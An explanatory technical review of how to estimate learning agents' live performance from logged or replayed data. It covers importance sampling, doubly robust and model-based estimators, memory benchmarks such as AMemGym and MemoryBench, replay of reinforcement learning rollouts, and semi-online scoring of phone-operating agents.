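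Importance sampling becomes less reliable as sessions get longer because the weights multiply at each step. Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability and π takes one of them 70% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.4 or 0.6. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of (1.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 1.16 per step, reaching about 4.4 after 10 steps and 1,670 after 50. Dividing the number of sessions by this figure gives a rough effective sample size. A million logged sessions are equivalent to about 227,000 sessions under π if each has 10 steps, about 600 if each has 50, and less than one if each has 100. In long sessions, most weights are close to zero, and the estimate depends on a handful of sessions with enormous weights.

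A model-based estimate avoids the weights. The evaluator uses the log to fit a model of the starting situations d̂₀, the environment's responses T̂ and the rewards r̂, and then runs π inside it:

V̂ = E[Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)], with s₀ ~ d̂₀, aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), sₜ₊₁ ~ T̂(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Estimates from sessions simulated with a model vary less and do not require knowing the probabilities with which the logged actions were chosen. But if the model is wrong, simulating more sessions will not correct the estimate. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) warn in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the error can grow at least quadratically with the length of the evaluation, much as errors do in imitation learning.

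Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with importance weights. For a single decision with context x, action a, reward r and predicted reward Q̂(x, a), the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ v̂(xᵢ) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · (rᵢ − Q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where v̂(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · Q̂(x, a) is the reward that the model predicts for π. Suppose the model predicts that site B will succeed on 60% of requests. It then expects 66 successes from the 110 requests, and the log has 11 more than that. The corrected estimate is 60% + 10 × 11/1,000 = 71%, close to the true 70%. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is unbiased if either the logging probabilities or the model's predictions are correct.

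For longer tasks, the evaluator applies the correction backwards from the last step:

Dₜ = v̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Here ρₜ is the ratio of π to μ at step t, Q̂ now predicts the total reward from that step onwards, and D is zero after the session ends. The estimate is the average of D₀ over all sessions. The ratios still multiply, but they now multiply only the model's errors, so a good model greatly reduces the variance. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) extended this estimator and introduced a new way to combine model-based and importance-sampling estimates. The resulting estimates often had mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods.

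*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) compares three kinds of weights on 128 policies for sending phone notifications, using a simulation where each policy's true value is known. Multiplying the ratios over the whole session gave the lowest bias and the highest variance. Weights based on how often each policy visits a given state balanced bias and variance better.

### Simulating how a learner would have learned

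These formulas apply to a policy that the evaluator can specify in advance, but a learner's policy changes with the feedback it gets. As Mandel and colleagues point out, the evaluator can't just train a learner on 70% of a log and test it on the other 30%, because the learner would have collected different data live. To evaluate the learning itself, the evaluator has to respond to each of the learner's actions as the real environment would.

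Mandel and colleagues propose three ways to estimate a learner's live performance from logged data. One of them, the queue-based evaluator, sorts the logged steps into piles by situation and action. Each time the learner acts, the evaluator removes a response from the matching pile, and the simulation ends when it needs a response from an empty pile. This method doesn't require knowing the probabilities with which the logged actions were chosen, so it can be used when, for instance, the log contains doctors' decisions.

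Per-state rejection sampling groups the logged steps by situation only. The evaluator draws a step and accepts it with probability π(a | s)/(M · μ(a | s)), where M is the largest value of π/μ across the actions in that situation. With uniform logging and a deterministic learner, this is the same as Yahoo's match-or-skip rule. It rejects fewer steps if the learner acts partly at random. If the learner gives one of ten actions a probability of 55% and the others 5% each, M is 5.5 and the evaluator accepts about 18% of the steps, compared with 10% for a deterministic learner.

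Per-episode rejection sampling accepts or rejects whole sessions, and after a rejection it returns the learner to its state before that session. The evaluator does not have to decide which situations count as the same, but long sessions are a problem for the same reason as in importance sampling.

All three methods give the learner responses with the correct distribution for as long as the simulation runs, but the point at which it stops can still cause bias. Suppose the logging policy took action 1 in 99% of sessions, while the learner takes it half the time. The log has plenty of data on what follows action 1, so simulations in which the learner takes it tend to last longer. An average over the simulations still running will overrepresent action 1's rewards. Per-episode sampling avoids this bias if M stays fixed at a high enough value, but in the experiments that version usually accepted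 hardly any sessions unless they were short.

The researchers tried the methods on records of 11,550 players of *Treefrog Treasure*, a game that teaches fractions. The learner chose among 11 settings for the game's number lines. With four decisions per player and a learner that acted partly at random, per-episode sampling simulated about 261 players on average before the data ran out, and per-state sampling about 174. Thousands of records therefore showed only how the learner would have done with its first few hundred players. In a small artificial environment, the researchers also compared per-state sampling with a model fitted to 100 logged steps. The model never ran out of data, but it made the learner appear to learn much faster than it really did. Per-state sampling was much more accurate, though it stopped when it ran out of usable data.

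*Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) calls this task offline learner simulation and proposes two measures for it. Efficiency is the number of steps a simulation lasts before it runs out of data. Fidelity is how closely the simulated learning matches the real learning, measured as the root-mean-square difference between the two learning curves over the same number of steps. Calculating fidelity requires the real curve, so evaluators can use it to validate a simulator on test problems but not to measure the simulation's accuracy for a learner that nobody has run live.

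Tang and colleagues designed their own method for observations that never repeat exactly, such as camera images. Sorting logged steps by such observations would leave only one step in each group. They instead train a neural network to group observations that have the same possible pasts and futures, then apply per-state rejection sampling to the groups. In their main test, a learner had to cross a 5 × 5 grid but saw only the coordinates of a random point in its current cell. The log contained a million steps by a policy that moved at random. Each epoch in the table is 5,000 learning steps, and a run could last at most 50 epochs.

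| How the simulator chose the next logged step | Efficiency (epochs) | Error in the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| By true grid cell, with rejection sampling | 17 | 0.173 |
| By learned group, with rejection sampling | 16 | 0.203 |
| By situation, without rejection sampling | 50 | 1.148 |
| With rejection sampling, ignoring the situation | 50 | 1.221 |
| At random | 50 | 1.514 |

The learned groups did almost as well as the true cells, although 16 epochs are only 80,000 steps, or 8% of the log. The simulators that ran for all 50 epochs had errors more than five times as large. The learned grouping was still far from perfect, since it had 20 groups for 25 cells and some groups combined cells that were not next to each other. In a separate check, some simulated walks jumped from the starting corner to the lower right of the grid, which is impossible in the real environment. The learning curve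 hardly showed this. Tang and colleagues caution that matching curves are necessary for an accurate simulation but do not prove its accuracy.

### Language-model agents and learned world models

Estimating live performance from logged data is harder for language-model agents. Their actions are text, so two agents rarely produce exactly the same one, and the situation includes the whole history, which also rarely repeats. The log may come from several models and prompts, and a closed service may not provide the probabilities of its outputs.

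Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured how extreme the importance weights become. They compared agents with the models that produced the logs, using four text-based benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), ScienceWorld (science experiments), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). When the tested agents took random actions half the time, the natural logarithm of a session's weight reached a magnitude of 35 on ALFWorld, which corresponds to a weight about 10¹⁵ times larger or smaller than 1.

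Their alternative, ADWM, is a model-based estimator. It learns from logged sessions how the environment responds and then lets the tested agent act inside this learned world:

1. An encoder turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers.
2. An adapter converts these numbers into a form that the tested language model can read as input, and the agent writes its next action.
3. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces the next observation from the history and the action.
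4. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the session has ended. If it has not, the process repeats.

The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated sessions. A language model could also simulate the environment, but it would write each observation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early error could affect the rest of the page. The diffusion model generates the whole observation together, although errors can still accumulate from one step to the next.

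ADWM also steers each new observation towards futures in which the logged behaviour is likely under the tested agent's policy. This is questionable, because the next page in a real shop depends on what the agent has done, not on what it is likely to do later. With the full ratio of π to μ, the steering term would average to one and disappear. It remains because μ is unknown and Liu and colleagues leave μ out, which they describe as a way to keep the simulation close to the logged data. The simulated environment may therefore show the agent familiar situations more often than the real one would. The steering still seems to help, since agreement with the real ranking on WebShop fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it, although this was a single run.

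These agreement figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the policies are ranked in the same order as in the real environment and −1 means the reverse order. To get policies of different quality, Liu and colleagues made each agent act at random on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its steps. ADWM's correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across six comparisons and averaged 0.82. Importance sampling averaged −0.61 and doubly robust estimation −0.15, even though these methods were given the logging model's probabilities. Self-normalised importance sampling scored 0.90 or higher in three comparisons, but the researchers attribute its positive scores to ties caused by weights too small for the computer to represent.

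The evidence for ADWM is still thin. Five of the six comparisons involve only five policies each, so a correlation of 0.90 means one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. For one of the ALFWorld agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking versions of one agent that differ in how often they act at random is also easier than choosing between two competent agents, which is what developers usually have to do. The most informative comparison combines ten policies from two differently trained HotpotQA agents, and its correlation was 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

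Liu and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the predicted success rates, which can be wrong even when the ranking is correct. The adapter must be fitted to each new language model, and the steering uses the model's internal gradients, so an outside evaluator could not apply the method to an agent available only through a closed service. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates with ADWM and then doing a small number of live runs on the best ones or those that are hardest to tell apart.

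The tested agents were also fixed policies, so these results do not show how well ADWM would simulate an agent that learns from one session to the next.

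## Experiments that give the same learner its own or recorded interactions

An experiment can test directly how much a learner's own experience matters by running the same learner twice, once on interactions it takes part in and once on recorded ones, and giving it the same test both times. The recordings in the experiments below come from a stronger model, from the learner's own base model, from a model of human choices and, in one case, from an earlier run of the same training. Recordings from sources closer to the learner are not consistently better substitutes for its own interactions.

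### AMemGym's two sets of conversations

AMemGym tests assistants that remember personal details. Cheng and colleagues build each test backwards from its questions. They draw a persona from a pool of 100,000, and gpt-4.1 does the rest of the preparation:

1. It writes ten questions that this person might ask, and lists the facts on which a good answer depends, with a few possible values for each. A question about exercise, for instance, might depend on a knee injury and on working hours.
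2. It invents life events that change some of these facts ten times, which divides the simulation into 11 periods.
3. It writes messages in which the user will mention the facts in passing.
4. It writes a different answer to each question for every combination of values. An answer stays in the test only if a model can work out which combination it fits.

In the conversations that follow, a simulated user, also run by gpt-4.1, opens each session with a prepared message and then improvises replies to the assistant. After each period, the assistant answers all ten questions, each with four to seven options. With 20 users, this gives 2,200 answers per assistant.

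The memory score rescales an assistant's accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means doing as well as it would with the current facts provided. If guessing gives 20% accuracy and having the facts gives 80%, an accuracy of 38% is a memory score of 0.3.

Human annotators checked whether the facts appeared in the conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, the user conveyed them with an average quality of 99.1%, and across 40 conversations the user's later remarks were consistent with them 99.2% of the time. An assistant with a low score had therefore usually been given the information it needed.

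In AMemGym's off-policy condition, the assistant builds its memory from gpt-4.1's conversations with the same users. The prepared opening messages reveal the important facts whatever the assistant says, so the on-policy and off-policy conditions differ only in the rest of each session. AMemGym is therefore a mild test of what replay misses, because an assistant that is good at eliciting information gains little when users volunteer the facts anyway.

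### Which systems change rank

Cheng and colleagues compared ten memory systems, all running on gpt-4.1-mini. In seven of them, a model decides what to note down, stores the notes outside the conversation and retrieves some of them later. These seven differ in how often they update the notes, how many recent messages they keep in view and how many notes they retrieve. The table lists these three numbers.

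| Memory system | Score on its own conversations | Score on gpt-4.1's conversations | Rank (own → recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective notes (2, 4, 30) | 0.291 | 0.253 | 1 → 4 |
| Selective notes (2, 8, 30) | 0.278 | 0.271 | 2 → 2 |
| Selective notes (2, 4, 10) | 0.275 | 0.273 | 3 → 1 |
| Selective notes (4, 4, 30) | 0.262 | 0.229 | 4 → 7 |
| Selective notes (2, 0, 30) | 0.261 | 0.262 | 5 → 3 |
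| Selective notes (2, 4, 50) | 0.251 | 0.248 | 6 → 5 |
| Selective notes (8, 4, 30) | 0.233 | 0.221 | 7 → 8 |
| Retrieval of raw messages (2, 4, 30) | 0.227 | 0.241 | 8 → 6 |
| No memory beyond the context window | 0.203 | 0.198 | 9 → 10 |
| Notes kept in the context window | 0.172 | 0.199 | 10 → 9 |

Only one system keeps its rank, although the two rankings have a correlation of 0.79. Replay would mislead a developer choosing settings. Systems do best on their own conversations with four recent messages in view, but under replay four is the worst of the three options. Replay also wrongly favours retrieving 10 notes over 30. Updating more often, however, is better in both conditions. A developer who trusted replay would choose the system in the third row and lose only 0.016 compared with the best one.

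Cheng and colleagues think the ranks change because what a memory system stores and looks up is closely tied to how it converses. This is plausible but doesn't fit the pattern of changes well. The systems in the first, third and sixth rows take notes in the same way and differ only in how many they retrieve. The one that retrieves 30 scored 0.038 lower on recorded conversations, while those that retrieve 10 and 50 scored only 0.002 and 0.003 lower. Unfamiliar conversations seem unlikely to hurt only the middle setting. Chance is a simpler explanation, especially because the top system in a noisy ranking probably benefited from luck and is likely to do worse in the next one.

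The comparison reports one score per system and condition without error bars, so the noise has to be estimated. If the 2,200 answers were independent, and accuracy were 20% from guessing and 80% with the facts, the standard error would be about 0.017 for a score of 0.29 and about 0.024 for the difference between two such scores. The real noise is made smaller than this by using the same questions in both conditions, and larger by asking the same user each question 11 times. By this rough estimate, all ten changes in the table are within two standard errors. The experiment may well have found a real effect on some memory systems, but showing which ones would take repeated runs.

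The eight base language models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which had no memory beyond their context windows, mostly kept their ranks. The main exception is gemini-2.5-flash-lite, whose score dropped from 0.269 to 0.204, moving it from third to fifth. This drop is about 2.7 times the standard error given above, and is the clearest sign in the experiment that the source of the conversations matters. The other change, gpt-4.1's rise from fifth to third, is a result of the design. The recorded conversations were its own, so its score stayed at 0.244 while two models that had been level with it or ahead of it lost points.

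The base models' scores changed at least as much as the memory systems' scores, by an average of 0.020 for the seven models other than gpt-4.1 and 0.014 for the memory systems. This counts against Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that base models are less affected because they converse in similar ways. The base models kept their ranks because their scores were further apart to begin with. Their eight scores covered a range of 0.187, while the memory systems' ten scores covered a range of 0.119. Whether replay preserves a ranking therefore depends heavily on how different the candidates are. Replay can separate a strong model from a weak one and still not help in choosing between two settings of the same system.

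In another AMemGym experiment, the system that keeps its notes in the context window revised its own note-taking instructions over several cycles of conversation and feedback. Its score rose from 0.172 to 0.197, whether the feedback contained only the test questions or also the system's answers and the correct ones. Without any such revision, the same system had gained slightly more, 0.027, when gpt-4.1's conversations replaced its own. An evaluator who tested it on its own conversations before training and on recorded ones afterwards could therefore report an improvement even if the system had learned nothing.

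### MemoryBench's two learning curves

MemoryBench's simulated users criticize the learner's answers, so their feedback depends more directly on what the learner did than the facts supplied by AMemGym's users. The benchmark, by Ai and colleagues, has three modules. A task provider draws cases from 11 public datasets, including legal judgments, science news, stories and questions about long dialogues, and splits them 4:1 into training and test cases. A simulated user, normally run by the model Qwen3-32B, reacts to the learner's answers on the training cases. A performance monitor scores the learner's answers on the test cases, for which the learner never receives feedback. In the main experiments, all the learners use the same base model, Qwen3-8B, and differ only in their memory systems.

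The on-policy version repeats three steps:

1. The learner answers 100 randomly chosen training cases and discusses each with the simulated user, for up to three rounds.
2. It adds the 100 dialogues to its memory.
3. It answers the entire test set, and the monitor records the score.

The stepwise off-policy version replaces the first step with 100 dialogues generated in advance. In most of these, the assistant was Qwen3-8B without memory. The learner therefore reads criticism of mistakes that its own base model made, which is much closer to its own experience than the gpt-4.1 conversations in AMemGym were. Answers to questions about long dialogues depend on what each system retrieves, so for those Ai and colleagues instead generated a separate log for each system.

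For the first batch, the two versions should be almost the same, because the learner has no feedback in its memory yet and answers much as its base model would. From the second batch on, a learner that benefits from criticism makes different mistakes. Feedback on its own interactions covers these new mistakes, while the recorded feedback still covers the old ones. If this difference matters, a system's two learning curves should start together and then separate. The curves also show how many dialogues a system needs to reach a given score and whether further feedback starts to make it worse, neither of which is visible in a final score.

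Small gaps between the curves mean little, however, because the two versions do not use the same cases in the same order, and a system may get a more useful batch in one of them by chance. Ai and colleagues also report that scores fluctuated significantly from step to step, especially on academic and legal tasks.

There are on-policy curves only for systems that could finish within a day. The memory system Mem0 averaged 27 seconds per test case with a long input and a long output, so one pass through 240 test cases would take 1.8 hours and ten passes would take 18 hours, not counting the time to answer and store training cases. MemoryOS, another memory system, needed 15 to 21 seconds to store each case, compared with less than 0.6 seconds for simple retrieval. The time limit is most likely to exclude elaborate memory systems, yet the designers of these systems have the greatest need to know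 how well the systems learn from their own mistakes.

The benchmark's main finding therefore comes from replay. None of the three purpose-built memory systems consistently beat simple retrieval from the same logs. On legal tasks, for example, keyword search over individual messages scored 0.501 on a normalised scale, the base model without memory 0.464, and the purpose-built systems 0.468, 0.445 and 0.429. Results from AMemGym are a reason to check this finding on-policy. Its default system, which keeps selective notes, beat retrieval of raw messages by 0.064 on the systems' own conversations but by only 0.012 on recorded ones. Replay might also understate the purpose-built systems in MemoryBench, although its recordings are closer to the learners and the gap in AMemGym is uncertain.

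### Checking the simulated criticism

Both versions of MemoryBench depend on a simulated user. Ai and colleagues tested the simulated user on 200 training cases by hiring professional annotators to write feedback on the same answers. Nine other people then compared the human and simulated feedback in pairs, with three judging each case. Kappa in the table measures how much the judges agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

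| Judged quality | Agreement (kappa) | Simulated feedback preferred | Human feedback preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.093 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevance | 0.380 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Overall | 0.273 | 59.0% | 41.0% |

Ai and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell the two apart. The figures support this for naturalness, where the judges split evenly and hardly agreed with each other, but not for relevance, where people could tell the difference. On relevance, the judges agreed more often and preferred the simulated feedback in 59.5% of 200 cases, which is about 2.7 standard errors above an even split.

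That may be because the simulator's instructions include the reference answer or marking criteria for most tasks, so its feedback can identify exactly what is missing. A real user who asks for a legal summary usually doesn't have a correct one to compare it with. Both versions of the test in MemoryBench could therefore overstate how well a learner would use feedback from real users. The sample also came from the off-policy logs, so the check did not cover feedback on answers that a learner's memory had already changed.

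To test whether the feedback is useful, Ai and colleagues also let the base model answer a question again after reading the criticism of its first attempt. On creative writing, its score rose from 5.35 to 6.74 out of 10. Feedback may account for only part of this gain, because the same model scored 6.69 without feedback on the benchmark's test cases of this type, so something else may have lowered the first-attempt scores. On legal judgments, the gains were mostly two or three percentage points.

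Replacing the simulator's model with one from another company, Mistral, left the ranking of memory systems on legal tasks mostly unchanged, so the choice of simulator model does not account for most of the ranking. Both simulators had the same access to the reference answers, however, so this test cannot show whether that access affected the ranking.

The simulator can press buttons as well as write. In line with studies of real users, it rates about 6.5% of answers, and 86% of those ratings are likes. On tasks with long answers, it also presses "copy", about four times as often as "like". A batch of 100 cases would produce six or seven ratings, perhaps one of them a dislike. With so little criticism per batch, it matters a great deal whether a single dislike concerns a mistake the learner still makes.

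### Networks that never act

The gap was much larger in an earlier reinforcement learning experiment. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on Atari games. One network in each pair played the game, and both learned from the same stored record of its experience. The other, passive network had the same architecture and learning algorithm but different random starting weights, and it never chose an action during training. When the researchers let the passive network play, it usually did far worse than its partner.

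The design was modelled on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which one kitten walked around a small arena while its movements carried another kitten in a basket. The two saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal visual control of its movements.

The passive network had the same data from which its partner learned to play well, so the data contained the necessary information. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to two things combined: a network's estimates for one situation affect its estimates for others, and the passive network has no influence on which situations the data cover. An active network that overrates a move will make it, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but a passive network can go on overrating the move for as long as its partner avoids it.

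These were small game-playing networks whose weights changed with every update. An assistant that saves notes for a fixed language model has less opportunity to go wrong in this way, which may partly explain why the differences in AMemGym are much smaller.

### Replaying a training run from its own records

A passive network differs from its partner in its starting weights. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They trained a language model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, in which a checker gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. They saved every batch of rollouts (the complete answers the model generated during training) with its rewards. They then returned to the original starting model and repeated the same updates on the same batches in the same order.

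With reproducible arithmetic, replaying the rollouts would give the same model as the original run at every step. But the replayed model improved at first and then collapsed. By step 100 of a 1,000-step run, it solved almost none of the problems in MATH-500, a standard maths test. A version that reweighted the rollouts, much as importance sampling does, performed similarly to the original until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

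To see why, write π for the original model at some step, π̂ for the replayed one, r for an answer's reward and p for the original model's success rate on the problem. Apart from a weight for each problem, the update moves π̂ in the direction

E[(r − p) · ∇ log π̂(y)], with answers y drawn from π

Correct answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Subtracting p, called the baseline, makes the updates less noisy. Sheng and colleagues show that this direction is the gradient of

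p · [ −KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂) ]

where π⁺ is the distribution of the original model's correct answers, and KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first term pulls the replayed model towards the correct answers. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the replayed model away from the original. In live training, the model that learns is also the model that generates the answers, so the two distributions are the same and the second term has no effect. In replay, small numerical differences are enough to separate them, and the second term can then make the gap grow with each update.

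In live training, the model receives fewer penalties for a particular wrong answer as it becomes less likely to give that answer. In replay, the penalties occur as often as the original model gave the answer, even if the replayed model has almost stopped giving it. Here too, live feedback depends on what the model does, even though both runs use the same problems and no outside environment responds to the model.

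Sheng and colleagues also trained the starting model to imitate the saved rollouts, including both right and wrong answers, without using the rewards. With one update per batch, the imitator's learning curve stayed close to the original's, and the gap averaged over the run was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. Imitation minimises KL(π ‖ π̂), which the baseline term increases, so it corrects small differences instead of enlarging them.

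The order of the batches affected the imitator's performance. When the researchers presented them in reverse, its score on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, close to the original's final score, then fell back to 57% as it reached the early batches. For one model, training repeatedly on the last batch alone recovered most of the gain from 1,000 steps. On a set of logic puzzles, this reduced the gap to the original's final performance from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9. A smaller model needed about 50 batches to get equally close on school maths.

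Sheng and colleagues infer that much of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers, and that learning them afterwards is comparatively easy. Comparing learning methods on saved rollouts can therefore be misleading. Imitation succeeds and reinforcement learning fails on the archive, which contains good answers only because reinforcement learning found them. The order would be reversed in live training, where each method has to generate its own answers. A model that imitates all its own answers without rewards has, on average, nothing to learn from them, because it already produces them at the frequencies it is being trained to match.

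It is better to report the results of both repeated updates and imitation, and to treat neither as an estimate of how the method would perform in a new live run. An evaluator who reports only the repeated updates might conclude that the archive has lost the information, while reporting only imitation might suggest that the learner never needed to interact.

### Forced choices in psychology experiments

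Memory systems for language models can also be compared on forced histories, which are records that attribute to an agent choices it did not make. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turned 25 psychology experiments into interactive environments to test how human-like language-model agents are. Researchers more often replay the written record of a participant's session, which may include "you previously chose option A" when the model would almost certainly have chosen B.

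Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network for each experiment to predict what people do next, given everything so far, so that they could score choices in situations that no participant reached. An agent's score is the average log probability that this network assigns to the agent's choices. A score of −0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%.

Four experiments compared forced and free histories, each using two language models and four ways of managing memory: no memory, the full history, the last six records, or the six most relevant ones. In replay, the history came from a network that imitates people, not from actual participants. The agent proposed a choice at each step, but the environment carried out the network's choice, and the agent's memory recorded that choice as the agent's own. In the closed-loop condition, the environment carried out the agent's choices. Five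 repetitions of each combination gave 160 matched pairs of sessions.

About half of the actions in the agents' memory (43% to 53% of steps) were forced choices that they would not have made themselves. In Castle, a two-stage game in which the player first chooses a door, the second-stage options differed between the matched sessions in two-thirds of rounds.

On average, memory raised the score by 0.389 in replay and by 0.265 in the closed loop. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.117 to 0.519, so the difference could easily be zero. Results also differed widely between experiments, so the table gives the gain from memory in each one, averaged over the two models and three kinds of memory.

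| Experiment | Gain from memory in replay | Gain from memory in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa gambling task (choosing among decks of cards) | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Weather classification | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Castle | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Social bandit (choosing among options with cues from other people) | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Without Castle, the average gain would be 0.22 in both conditions. In the gambling task, replay understates the benefit of memory, and for one of the two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it shows no benefit. Four experiments are too few to establish which pattern is typical.

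The best kind of memory changed between replay and the closed loop in four of the eight combinations of experiment and model. This is weak evidence against replay, because in all four cases the top two were within 0.01 of each other in at least one condition. The weather task is more informative. With DeepSeek, all four kinds of memory had a typical probability between 47% and 49% in replay, but they ranged from 58% to 74% in the closed loop, where the full history was clearly ahead and the other two kinds of memory were worse than none. Replay's main failure there was missing this difference rather than picking the wrong winner, although five repetitions are too few to be sure how large the difference is.

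Closed-loop scores can also mislead by favoring an agent that always makes the same choice, a weakness that replay helps to expose. Such an agent creates a history of repetition, and a network trained on people's choices then predicts more repetition. Across 20 experiments, Cao and colleagues found that the network gave a typical probability of 74% to a policy of repeating the best single choice in the closed loop, higher than the 65% for real participants. In the four replay experiments, where the forced histories varied as people's choices do, the best constant choice got only 28%, compared with 44% to 49% for agents with memory.

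Actual agents also benefit from this weakness in the score. GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history scored above the human reference in Castle, while choosing the same door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time. The network that imitates people repeated its previous door about half the time. Cao and colleagues could recover choice probabilities for two models. For those two, most of the gain from three of the four kinds of memory tested in the closed loop came from more predictable choices, not from choices closer to people's. For this score, forced histories are the fairer test of whether an agent responds to events as a person would, because the agent can't become easier to predict by repeating its own choices.

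## Phone-operating agents and semi-online scores built from recordings

In replay tests, phone-operating agents also read a forced history, which comes from the recording rather than from their own earlier output. Two semi-online scores, SOP and SOEval, replace part of that history with the agent's own output but keep the recorded screens. Their developers report that these scores predict live performance better than replay does. If so, evaluators could learn much of what they would from a live test, with little more effort than a replay takes.

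The history matters because agents keep notes in it. One task in AndroidWorld, a live benchmark, asks the agent to open a picture of a receipt in a gallery app and type the transactions into a file in another app. An agent that writes the date, item and price in its reasoning can reread them after it has left the gallery app. Lu and colleagues found that their agent did this successfully over 12 steps, while a version trained only to imitate recordings lost the information. Replay usually leaves such notes out, so it can't show whether the agent takes useful ones.

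### Two scoring rules and a five-step task

Lu and colleagues built SOP (Semi-Online Performance) on the test tasks of AndroidControl. For each recorded task, the evaluator does the following:

1. Show the agent the goal, the current recorded screen, and its own earlier actions and reasoning.
2. Compare the action it proposes with the recorded one.
3. If they match, add the agent's output to its history and go to the next recorded screen.
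4. If they differ, end the attempt.

Suppose there are N tasks, the agent completes sᵢ steps of task i before its first mismatch, and the recording has tᵢ steps. Then

Progress = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ/tᵢ

Task success = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[sᵢ = tᵢ]

SOP score = (Progress + Task success) / 2

where 1[sᵢ = tᵢ] is 1 if the agent matched every step of the task and 0 otherwise.

SOEval, by Qu and colleagues, moves on to the next recorded screen whether or not the agent's action matches the recorded one. If the match is exact, SOEval adds the agent's action and reasoning to the history. Otherwise, it adds the recorded action and discards the agent's reasoning. The main result is step accuracy over the whole recording.

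Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb. The person in the recording opened the settings, scrolled down, tapped "Sound", tapped "Do Not Disturb" and switched it on. The agent proposes the same actions except at step three, where it taps the search icon instead of "Sound".

| Measure | Result | What the agent sees at step four |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy in replay | 80% | The sound menu, and a history of three recorded actions |
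| SOP progress | 40% | Nothing, because the attempt has ended |
| SOP task success | 0% | Nothing |
| Step accuracy in SOEval | 80% | The sound menu, and a history of its own first two steps and the recorded third |

The SOP score for this task is 20%. Replay and SOEval agree here only because the example assumes the agent makes the same choices in both. In practice, their different histories can lead it to choose differently at steps four and five.

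When an agent misses one step of a five-step task, its step accuracy is 80% wherever the miss occurs, but its SOP progress would be zero if it missed the first step and 80% if it missed the last. SOP therefore reflects some of the compounding of errors that step accuracy leaves out. An agent that matches each step with an independent probability of 80% would average 54% progress and 33% task success on five-step tasks.

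On a real phone, the agent might have typed "do not disturb" into the search box and finished just as quickly, but all the measures in the table count its tap as a mistake. In an example from Qu and colleagues, based on a recorded search for hotels in London, the agent GUI-Owl-7B sometimes scrolled through the results, as in the recording, and sometimes pressed Enter to run the search again. Pressing Enter might only have wasted a step, but SOP would have ended the attempt there.

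### AndroidWorld as a yardstick

Researchers usually check these scores against AndroidWorld, which runs tasks on emulated phones and uses programs to check whether the agent completed them. Any sequence of actions that completes the task counts as a success, and the agent can go back after a mistake.

AndroidWorld's results also contain measurement error. For an agent with a true success rate of 34%, one run through the 116 tasks has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so agents a few points apart may be equally good. Scores also depend on the set-up. Lu and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 22.0%, but at 14.9% with the prompt they used for their own experiments. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, had to rewrite the connection to the emulators and the checking code to run the benchmark on their computing cluster, then confirmed that a known agent's score, 32.8%,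 agreed with others' results. Because of such variation, even an ideal offline score would not correlate perfectly with published AndroidWorld results.

### How well SOP predicts live success

Lu and colleagues measure agreement by R², the share of the variation in live success that a linear fit accounts for. They report an R² of 0.934 for SOP, 0.470 for replay on AndroidControl, and 0.398 for replay on GUI Odyssey, a set of recorded tasks that span several apps.

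The paper's own results support a smaller advantage for SOP. Its main table has 11 entries with both an SOP score and an AndroidWorld result, and a linear fit between the two has an R² of about 0.57. The published 0.934 presumably comes from a different selection of agents. For the nine agents that also have both replay scores, R² with AndroidWorld is about 0.71 for SOP, 0.50 for AndroidControl replay and 0.27 for GUI Odyssey replay.

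The table below shows scores for some of the agents, in per cent. The four indented versions start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Lu and colleagues' prompt.

| Agent | Replay step accuracy (AndroidControl) | SOP score | Live success (AndroidWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | – | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
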